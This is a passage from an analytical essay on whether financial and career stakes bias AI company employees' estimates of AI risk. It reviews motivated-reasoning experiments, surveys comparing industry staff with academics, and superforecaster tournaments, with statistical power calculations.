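The bias appeared where the evidence was ambiguous. When 280 of the 400 dots were red, the average estimate was 89% in the first condition and 91% in the second. When 215 were red, it rose from 59% to 68%. Estimates for some ambiguous grids rose little or not at all, but the overall pattern fits the earlier finding that wishes influence judgments most when the facts are unclear.

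In another condition, investors again bore only a quarter of the loss, but nobody bore the rest. They had the same financial interest as when they had a partner, yet their estimates were less than 1 point higher than when they bore the whole loss, a difference that could easily be chance. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues conclude that investors with a partner came to think the gamble was safer so that they could risk a stranger's money without feeling that they were doing something wrong.

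Investors put in more money when failure would hurt a partner than when it would hurt nobody. In a separate task with known probabilities, they invested slightly less when a partner would suffer. This suggests that they cared about the partner, but that their concern led them to invest more when they could adjust their estimates of the probabilities. The researchers hadn't expected this result and recommended repeating the experiment. Only 108 of the participants attended the sessions that included this condition.

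If the result applies to AI companies, how much equity people hold may predict their bias less well than how much they would mind doing harm. An engineer with no equity who would be horrified to endanger the public might have a stronger motive to believe that a model is safe than a colleague with valuable shares who doesn't much care. The colleague would still have the larger stake on the coding sheet. But the engineer could also protect their self-respect by quitting, without changing their beliefs.

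It is harder to tell whether the investors believed their estimates. In the later sessions they could earn €2 per condition for accurate estimates, which made no detectable difference to their answers. That counts against deliberate exaggeration, though €2 may not outweigh the wish to look decent in front of an experimenter. Their larger investments are better evidence that they believed their estimates, because they were risking some of their own money.

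Islam (2021), in *Motivated Risk Assessments*, found a similar effect outside the laboratory. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he randomly varied people's incentive to visit a café. Those with a high incentive went more often and rated going as less risky. They lowered their ratings before the visit and without new information, so they had not learned from an uneventful trip.

### Optimism at work

A laboratory stake lasts an hour or two, whereas a job lasts years. Researchers who study jobs usually have to rely on differences they didn't create, so selection and the other rival explanations become possible again.

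From 2005 to 2007, Google ran internal prediction markets where employees bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. Each contract paid one unit of play money if the event happened, so a price of 0.46 meant traders collectively gave it a probability of about 46%. Winnings became tickets in a raffle worth $10,000 a quarter, or between $25 and $100 for each active trader.

Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, studied the bets of 1,463 Google employees and found that they overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company by about 10 percentage points. The error was largest on questions with two possible answers, where the better outcome for Google traded at an average of 46% but happened only about 20% of the time. Employees were only slightly optimistic on questions with five possible answers. Bad luck for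 Google is an unlikely explanation, since its share price more than tripled over the period.

Google employees were too optimistic about things they controlled, such as finishing projects and opening offices, but not about demand for Google's products. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) compared Google's prediction markets with those at Koch Industries, a maker of fuels and basic materials, and found almost no bias when Koch employees bet on outside events such as commodity prices. This could mean that people are biased about their own work but fairly sensible about the rest of the world. However, participants at Koch had also placed far more bets each, an average of 220 compared with 48 at Google, so practice may explain part of the difference.

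The link with the share price is the nearest thing in these data to a random experiment, because employees don't choose how the shares move from day to day. When Google's shares rose by 2%, prices for optimistic outcomes were 3 to 4 points higher than on an average day. The effect disappeared within about two days. If good news about the company had caused both changes, the extra optimism should have lasted, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute it to mood. *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, a later paper by Cowgill and Zitzewitz, reports that share-price movements affected mood and many kinds of behaviour more among employees with larger grants of shares and options. That suggests that the size of a stake matters, but a temporary mood is very different from a settled belief about the future.

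New employees were more optimistic than those who had worked at Google for longer, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people become steadily more biased the longer they depend on a company. Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that new hires, most of whom came straight from university, may have mistaken company targets for forecasts, even though Google advised staff to set targets that they would meet only about 65% of the time. The bias also shrank over the two and a half years as traders gained experience and the less skilled ones stopped betting.

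People who worked on a project, and their friends, also tended to bet on its success. They may have believed in it, but they also had a reason to pretend, because managers could see the prices on the home page of Google's internal website, and a high price made a project look healthy. At least some employees were willing to bet against their bosses. At one company meeting, a senior executive joked that he was outraged by the "lack of brown-nosing" after employees had bet heavily, and correctly, against one of management's goals. Still, the 10-point error probably reflects a mix of motivated reasoning, inexperience and flattery.

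Medical research involves larger sums and whole careers. The Cochrane review *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covered 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with independent ones. Sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. If half of independent studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

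Sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, such as whether researchers concealed which treatment the next patient would get. The difference may therefore come from decisions these checks miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. It may also pay only for trials of products that already look promising, which would be a selection effect and no fault of the researchers. The review measures published claims, so it can't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. It is more useful for judging how far to trust a company's published safety tests than for inferring what the company's scientists privately think.

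### What to expect at an AI company

The laboratory and Google results are easier to compare as odds. In the Berlin experiment, a rise of 4 points from an average of 45% multiplied the odds of success by about 1.2. The 10-point error at Google would multiply the odds by 1.5 if it moved an estimate from 50% to 60%. The lawsuit guesses are harder to convert because they were in dollars. The gap was about 22% of the sum in dispute and combined the biases of two opposing sides, so each side may have been off by about 11%.

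A reasonable first guess is that working for an AI company multiplies the odds a person gives to the convenient answer by 1.2 to 1.5. Someone who would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10% would put it between 7% and 8.5%. This is an extrapolation from very different settings, not a measurement.

Even so, it suggests that stakes explain only a small part of the disagreement. If one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, their odds differ by a factor of 99. If bias shifted each person's odds by a factor of 1.5, in opposite directions, it would account for a factor of only 2.25.

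The effect could be larger at AI companies, partly because a share grant worth millions is a much bigger stake than a course grade or a few euros. It's unclear how much the size of the stake matters, because Babcock and colleagues report that students who bargained for grades behaved much like those who bargained for cash. The effect could also be larger because people estimating the risk of extinction don't get quarterly results to correct them, as Google's traders did.

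Small biases can also accumulate. Suppose someone estimates the risk of catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of five steps, and would put each step at 50% if they had no stake. Their estimate would be about 3.1%. If their stake lowers each probability to 45%, the estimate falls to 1.8%. At 40% it falls to 1.0%, so a bias that is hard to notice in any single judgment would have cut the final estimate by two thirds.

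Other differences point to a smaller effect. Many people at AI companies were worried about the risks before they joined, and some have staked their reputations on taking them seriously. Google's employees were optimistic about their own projects but not about demand for its products, so AI staff may be much more biased about their company's safeguards than about AI in general. An error of 10 points seems plausible when they predict whether a safety problem will be fixed before a launch, but less plausible when they predict AI's effects on the world by 2100.

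A company's spokespeople may also come to believe what they say, as Little and Nunnari's debates suggested. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* gives the example of an auditor who argues that a client should keep her firm because she can help the client succeed. Those arguments then come to mind more easily when she has to judge whether the client will survive. None of the experiments on lawsuits or investments lasted long enough to measure the effect of arguing for an AI company for years.

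Researchers could directly test how stakes affect beliefs about AI by randomly giving volunteers either shares in an AI company or an equally valuable holding in an unrelated business, having everyone read the same safety report, and paying for accurate predictions of an independent evaluator's verdict. To test whether conscience matters more than money, they could ask some volunteers to help promote the product first. If answers varied as widely as they did in Berlin, where the standard deviation was about 30 points, the study would need roughly 880 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point effect, or 140 in each group for a 10-point effect. A survey of a few dozen employees that finds no sign of bias is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

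## Comparing AI company employees with academics in surveys

Without an experiment that randomly assigns AI shares, surveys can still compare people who already work for AI companies with people who study AI at universities. The two groups differ in much more than their stakes, and few company employees have taken part in the surveys so far. The results are evidence against a very large bias among employees, but they provide little evidence for or against a moderate one.

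### What a fair comparison needs

Surveys have to ask company employees and academics the same question, because small changes in wording can affect answers more than a respondent's employer does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2023 survey. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take before machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked the other half how likely this was within fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years. The estimate was 17 years with the first wording and 34 with the second. If company employees had received one version and academics the other, the survey would have shown a 17-year gap even if the two groups agreed completely. AI Impacts avoided this by assigning the versions at random.

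The question should also be about what respondents themselves believe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP's monthly surveys, which put the same questions to computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. In one question, panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress but corrected the wording after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post announcing the panel. An engineer who is privately certain of rapid progress but knows that most panelists doubt it could honestly answer 23%, and her answer wouldn't reveal her certainty or whether it came from owning shares in her company.

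Anonymity matters because staff who fear that their employer will read their answers may answer strategically. AI Impacts promised to anonymise its results. But removing names may not be enough. For example, reporting separately on the three most senior respondents from one company would make them easy to identify.

The groups also need clear definitions, because "industry" can include both a bank's fraud-detection team and a frontier AI company, and the two have very different stakes.

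Finally, an investigator should compare any difference between groups with the spread of answers within them, usually measured by the standard deviation, which is larger when answers vary more widely around their average. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents' estimates of the chance of human extinction or a similar loss of power averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If company staff gave estimates 3 points lower than academics on average, the gap would be only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and knowing where someone worked would barely help predict their estimate.

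### Opinions about catastrophe

Industry and academic respondents to the 2023 survey gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%. Grace and colleagues also asked people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table gives the median answer for each effect, and these medians don't have to add up to 100%.

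| Respondents | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in industry | 12.75% | 30% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Work in academia | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| First degree in Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| First degree in North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

Industry respondents put slightly more weight on good outcomes than academics did, as one would expect given their stakes. But the gap between people who studied in Asia and people who studied in North America is larger. If companies employ a higher share of people who studied in Asia than universities do, that alone could explain the difference between industry and academic respondents. The survey reports results by employer and by region separately, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

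The matching 5% medians are weaker evidence against bias than they look, partly because the record of stakes included no prediction about what company staff would say about AI in general. People also like round numbers, which could hide a bias. A bias of the size guessed at earlier would lower an estimate of 5% to between 3.4% and 4.2%, and many people who believed 4% would probably write 5%.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the 1,580 respondents gave extinction or a similar loss of power a median probability of 10% and an average of 18.3%. The median had doubled in 14 months, so a comparison between employers needs answers to the same question from the same date.

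Portfolio gives these figures for the sample as a whole. The survey paper warns that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Splitting the sample by employer would therefore mostly compare academics with people at other companies, and would leave out most of the staff with the largest stakes.

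A smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), included AI safety researchers as a separate group. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5. For the statement that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks from advanced AI, the average rating was 3.57 among industry respondents, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The published percentages and averages imply that there were only about 14 industry respondents and seven or eight safety researchers, so the gap of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be chance.

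The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is in the direction we would expect from their stakes. But Field found most of the safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety, and people are unlikely to apply for one unless they already think the risks are serious. His sample would show a gap of this kind even if nobody's wishes had affected their beliefs.

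Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Participants who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks were overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some participants who knew the term may also have read about AI safety because they were already worried.

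He also randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the other was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed after any of them. Five minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments.

### Claims closer to a company's business

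Respondents' stakes are a firmer basis for predicting their answers about narrower claims. For example, AI companies save money if they can train their models on any text or images they find online, so motivated reasoning should make their staff less willing to say that companies need permission.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report a University College London survey that put this question to researchers who had published AI papers. It received 4,260 usable responses in mid-2024. Among academics, 47% said companies should need explicit permission from whoever created the material, compared with 43% of industry researchers. They did not consider the difference statistically significant. Even if stakes caused the whole gap, they would have changed the answer of only about one industry researcher in 25, and 43% of industry researchers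 still chose the option that would cost companies most.

The other answers only partly suited the companies' interests. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. When asked to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, almost none mentioned the environment, compared with 2% of those at universities. But they were more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) and job losses (9% against 7%). Hype helps sell AI and supports share prices, so someone defending their stake should be less worried about it.

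These respondents may not have been criticising their own industry, because the hype category also included complaints about people who treat AI as evil. Chance may explain the smaller differences. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the worries into 51 categories, and with that many comparisons, two or three would normally pass the usual test of significance even if firms and universities didn't differ. The differences over hype and the environment are too large to be explained this way, but the difference over jobs may be due to chance.

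Whether people named hype as their main worry was related less to their employer than to their views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Only 2% of those who considered AGI inevitable named hype, compared with 10% of those who did not.

Field's survey also contains an answer that goes against the companies' interests. Industry respondents disagreed more strongly than academics with the statement that safety work often slows progress and wastes time (their average agreement was 1.86, against 2.29 for academics), but only about 14 people from industry responded.

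Given the record of stakes, company staff would also be expected to overestimate AI's economic value. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected relevant forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. Its final sample included 69 economists, 27 employees of companies that build or apply frontier models, and 25 policy researchers who specialise in AI. Most of its analyses pool the employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

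Economists and AI experts both expected the United States economy to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2030. For the late 2040s, the median AI expert expected 3.0% and the median economist 2.5%. The gap was wider when participants had to suppose that AI would surpass humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, with AI experts expecting growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s and economists 3.5%.

Company stakes would produce this pattern, but pooling employees with policy researchers makes it hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding equity raises employees' average growth forecast by 1 percentage point and that policy researchers agree with economists. Employees make up 27 of the 52 AI experts, so the pooled average would be only about half a point too high, and readers would underestimate the bias. If instead the employees agreed with the economists and the policy researchers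 caused the whole gap, readers would wrongly attribute it to equity. Policy researchers also have a reason to expect a dramatic impact, since it would make their field more important.

The economists might also be the ones who are wrong. Many cited the slow spread of earlier technologies as a reason to expect modest growth, which could be good judgment or a habit that fails for AI. To conclude that a stake biased the employees, an investigator would need to see their 27 answers separately and have some idea of the right answer.

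Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between the groups are small compared with the disagreement within them. For example, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of slow AI progress by 2030 between 16.5% and 60%.

### How large a bias a survey can miss

A standard formula gives the smallest difference between two groups that a survey has an 80% chance of detecting, measured in standard deviations:

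*Smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)*

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detection. For Karger and colleagues' 27 employees and 69 economists, the square root of 1/27 + 1/69 is about 0.227, so the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.227, or about 0.64 standard deviations.

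The table applies the formula to four surveys. The last column gives the limit for a question whose answers vary as much as AI Impacts' extinction estimates, which had a standard deviation of 23 points.

| Survey | Industry staff | Comparison group | Limit in standard deviations | Limit for extinction estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | About 14 | About 57 academics | 0.84 | 19 points |
| Karger and colleagues | 27 | 69 economists | 0.64 | 15 points |
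| Grace and colleagues | 330, if a quarter worked in industry | 991 academics | 0.18 | 4 points |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | At most 980 | About 3,280 at universities or research organisations | 0.10 | 2 points |

In 2023, the average estimate of the probability of extinction was 16%. A survey of 27 employees and 69 economists would therefore reliably detect a bias only if the bias reduced a typical estimate almost to zero.

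If the earlier guess about the size of the bias is right, it would lower an estimate of 10% by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, a survey would need about 920 people in each group. For a 1.5-point difference, it would need about 3,700 in each. Even the University College London survey could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more on a yes-or-no question, and the observed gap on its question about permission was 4 points.

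A null result from a small survey is very weak evidence against bias. If employees really gave estimates 3 points lower than economists, a survey of 27 employees and 69 economists would still have about a 91% chance of finding no significant difference. If there were no bias, that chance would be 95%. The likelihood ratio is 0.91 divided by 0.95, or 0.96, which would lower a 50% probability of bias to 49%.

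A null result is much stronger evidence against a large bias than against a small one. If the bias were 0.64 standard deviations, the survey would fail to detect it only 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a null result would be 0.21, which would lower a 50% prior probability of such a bias to about 17%.

Researchers could learn more from small samples by comparing the logarithms of people's odds instead of their percentages. A bias that divides everyone's odds by 1.5 lowers an estimate of 50% by 10 points, but it lowers an estimate of 1% by only a third of a point, so a comparison of percentages depends largely on the few people with high estimates. On the logarithmic scale, the same bias shifts everyone's estimate by the same amount, although researchers have to decide how to handle answers of 0%, because odds of zero have no logarithm.

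### Who chooses the job and who answers the survey

Larger samples don't remove selection effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new AI graduates put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and half put it at 20%. Companies hire 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, and universities hire the rest. The average estimate will be 9.2% in companies and 12.8% in universities. This 3.6-point gap is larger than the bias we are trying to measure, even though nobody's wishes have influenced their beliefs.

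Selection can also hide a bias. Anthropic's early employees mostly came from the AI safety community. If they joined with high estimates of the risk and their equity then lowered those estimates, their survey answers might match those of academics.

AI Impacts found a related pattern in older work, where researchers working on general AI expected it to arrive decades sooner than other AI researchers did. Motivated reasoning could explain this gap, because few people want to spend a career on something that won't exist until after they die. Another possible explanation is that people who already thought general AI was near had more reason to work on it. They may also have understood the subject better than colleagues who worked on, say, recognising faces. All three explanations would produce the same gap, so measuring it more precisely wouldn't help to choose between them. Finding out whether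 these researchers had more expertise would require a separate test of how accurate their forecasts were.

If careers gradually bias people, those who have invested more in the field should have different opinions from newcomers, because they have more to protect. Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task. That is some evidence against a strong career effect. However, experienced researchers also know more, and their knowledge could have offset any bias from their stake in the field.

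Surveys add another selection effect because most people who are invited don't respond. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part. It kept its invitations vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views about risk, and it offered $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. The University College London survey paid nothing and had a response rate of 7.6%.

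Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3%) completed the survey. It took an average of eight hours and paid experts $100 an hour. An employee with shares worth millions has little financial reason to spend a working day on a questionnaire for $800. The AI company employees who completed it may have had smaller financial stakes than their colleagues, or an unusual interest in the questions.

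### Comparing colleagues and following careers

A better comparison would be between employees of the same company who hold a lot of equity and those who depend mainly on their salary. Both groups have passed the same hiring process and can often see the same unreleased models and test results, so selection at hiring and better information are weaker explanations for a difference in their views of AI risk and benefit.

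Comparing employees who hold more equity with those who hold less doesn't remove differences in knowledge or in reasons for joining, because equity usually goes with seniority. Senior staff see more of the company's work, and those who joined early may have done so for different reasons. An investigator could get around this by comparing people who took the same job at slightly different times. Suppose two engineers each receive shares worth $300,000, one when the price is $10 and the other six months later when it is $30. The first gets 30,000 shares and the second gets 10,000. If the price later reaches $90, their stakes are worth $2.7 million and $900,000, mostly because of when they happened to start. If people who started when the share price was lower are consistently more confident in the company's safeguards, the difference is hard to attribute to expertise.

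The investigator should count the shares each person received rather than the shares they still hold. Employees who believe in the company are more likely to keep their shares, so current holdings could correlate with optimism even if owning shares doesn't affect anyone's judgment.

Finding enough people would be difficult. Detecting a 3-point difference in extinction estimates would take about 1,840 respondents, more than a third of Anthropic's estimated 5,300 employees. A more practical survey would ask about something where stakes should matter more, such as the chance that outside evaluators will find a serious fault in the company's next model. If bias shifted those answers by 10 points, and they varied as much as the extinction estimates, about 83 people in each group would be enough.

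Researchers can also survey the same people before and after they join a company, so that the results don't depend on whether companies attract optimists. They also need a similar group who stayed in academia, because everyone's opinion may be changing. AI Impacts' median doubled between two surveys, and a study that followed only new employees over that period might have concluded that working at a company makes people more worried. The best comparison group would be people who turned down an offer from the company, since they could have had the same job.

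Following the same people over time also reduces the sample size needed. If individuals' answers a year apart have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), detecting a 3-point change would take about 370 people who joined companies and 370 who did not, compared with 920 in each group for a single survey.

New employees gain information as well as a stake in the company, but their answers after leaving can help separate the two effects. Someone who became more optimistic because of reassuring test results still knows about those results after resigning, while someone who became optimistic because of their shares has less reason to remain so after selling them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a former employee who has sold their shares has a 0.5 probability of returning to their old opinion if the stake changed their mind and 0.2 if information did. Their return would then have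 a likelihood ratio of 2.5, raising the probability of motivated reasoning from 50% to 71%.

Some people leave a company because they have become worried about what it is doing. If their risk estimates rose while they still worked there and held shares, losing the stake can't have caused the rise. An investigator who questioned them only after they left would wrongly attribute the rise to losing the stake, which is a reason to ask at regular intervals.

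LEAP will question its members monthly for three years, according to Karger and colleagues, and some of them will probably change employers in that time. The panel could record the dates of those moves, ask members whether they own shares in AI companies, and keep questioning people who leave their original group. It would also have to report how many stop answering after they join a frontier company, because losing the people who acquire the largest stakes would make the rest of the panel look less biased than it is.

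## Comparing superforecasters with AI experts

Academics who study AI have their own stakes in it, so they are an imperfect comparison group for AI company staff. Superforecasters have fewer, because most have no career in AI and their income hardly depends on how dangerous people think it is. They also earned their title through a record anyone can check. Over a year or two, they answered questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, and researchers scored their answers once the outcomes were known.

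Superforecasters' track record covers only short-range questions, so it is weak evidence of how well they can forecast for 2100. Their recorded stakes also gave reason to expect them to lean slightly toward low estimates. If they and AI experts disagree about the danger, one group, both or neither could be biased.

### The 2022 tournament

XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 of them experts on AI or on other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. The experts typically worked at universities, research laboratories or think tanks. Matt Clancy describes the procedure in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters then discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise. Next, the organisers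 merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined teams argued and revised again. Finally, each team saw the forecasts and reasoning of other teams and had a last chance to revise. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the process.

The organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that helped other participants. A forum post by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute gives the final median forecasts for AI. A catastrophe here means AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

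| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The 6% and 1% figures are medians for extinction from any cause by 2100, but some accounts give them as the figures for AI extinction. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, makes this mistake at one point in Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), although he gives the right numbers earlier in the interview.

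Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, so their medians are rough. Still, their odds of a catastrophe by 2100 were about six times the superforecasters', and their odds of extinction were about eight times the superforecasters'. If the two groups were biased in opposite directions by the amounts guessed earlier, that would explain a factor of 2.25, leaving a factor of about 2.8 in the catastrophe estimates unexplained.

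### Paying people to predict each other

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes for forecasts made in 2022, and no one could ever collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For dates after 2030 they therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will answer. In the version proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), forecasters work in two separate teams, and each earns more the closer they come to the other team's median.

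A forecaster who expects the other team to research a question honestly can best predict that team's answer by researching the question too. The paper gives the example of three people who must estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match, so they could all write zero and win without doing any research. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the research, the other two can match her answer only by doing it as well.

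In a randomised experiment, people paid for predicting other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both did better than a control group with neither incentive. The method can go wrong if a forecaster expects the others to be biased, because she then earns money by predicting their bias. She also has a reason to ignore anything she knows that they don't. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to reduce the second problem. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

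XPT participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted others' forecasts most accurately tended to give lower estimates of risk. The fifth of AI experts who did this best gave a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. The difference was smaller among superforecasters, with a median of 1.82% for the top fifth and 2.13% for the whole group.

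The top fifth of AI experts was just five people, so their forecasts are weak evidence that better forecasters were less worried. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, but they were no better at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. They may have scored well because they already knew each other's views.

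The score can also favour low estimates for a reason unrelated to skill. Suppose the superforecasters' median is 2%. One participant believes the risk is 1% and guesses that the group's median is 2%. Another believes the risk is 30% and guesses 10%, assuming that others partly agree with him. The first participant gets the better score, even if the true risk is 30%. Reciprocal scores measure how well participants predict the group's opinions, so they are evidence about the risk itself only to the extent that the group is right.

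Long-range forecasts may be more useful than short-range ones for finding bias. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Their own forecasts were extreme at long range but not at short range. The researchers consider this consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing score. That fits the earlier finding that wishes affect beliefs most when a mistake won't soon be exposed.

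Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses people should make ordinary forecasts about the next two years and alarming ones about 2100. Someone who works among worried colleagues will naturally overestimate how many people share the worry. Both patterns would be likely without motivated reasoning, so they raise its probability only a little.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

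Few participants changed their minds during the XPT, even among the most active. Some blamed the format. One wrote afterwards that he had never had a productive exchange of this kind in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought 59 questions had spread the debate too thinly.

A follow-up in April and May 2023 dealt with both complaints by giving a small group one subject and eight weeks, with video calls. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. At the start, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics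 put it at 0.10%. At the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%. (An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.)

Even that small change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

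Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaged over the possible outcomes, learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of sceptic and concerned participants by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Although this tenfold increase would still leave them far below the concerned group, it means they were not reasoning like Kelly's dogmatist, who dismisses contrary evidence in advance.

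The sceptics and the concerned group did not converge, even though they had the same evidence and spent weeks explaining their reasoning to each other. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated cognition as one possible reason, but they also found ordinary reasons for the disagreement. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and they agreed that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (the sceptics gave this 90% and the concerned group 88%), but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humanity as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

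The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. Disagreement about how fast change will come would produce this pattern, but so would the two groups' interests. A danger that is centuries away attracts few grants today, so an expert with a career in AI risk gains mainly from the belief that the danger will come this century. A superforecaster can accept a 30% risk over a millennium and still assume that the next few decades will be fairly normal.

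Studying people's arguments more closely doesn't distinguish between these explanations. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what AI optimists and pessimists said on Lex Fridman's podcast, and likewise found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions rather than moral values. But it makes no claims about the speakers' motives, and notes that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that formed their opinions.

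### Why the experts might be too worried

Selection could explain much of the gap between XPT experts and superforecasters that is usually attributed to the experts benefiting from making their field sound dangerous. The organisers recruited partly through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum that asked applicants for their views on existential risk. According to a comment on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that quotes the tournament's report, about 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

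That difference alone could produce a large gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who attend such meetups put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% on average and everyone else puts it at 5%, whatever their profession. The experts would then average 11.3% and the superforecasters about 6.4%, even if working on AI had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters. Debating existential risk with strangers for months is a more unusual choice for a professor than for a superforecaster, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The 2023 collaboration deliberately selected experts who were already concerned about AI risk, based on suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. The gap between 20% and 0.12% therefore can't be used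 to estimate how much experts in general differ from superforecasters.

The experts might also have known more than the superforecasters. McCluskey doubted this in an account that Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a fraction of the participants. Forecasting skill doesn't settle the matter either, because the two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

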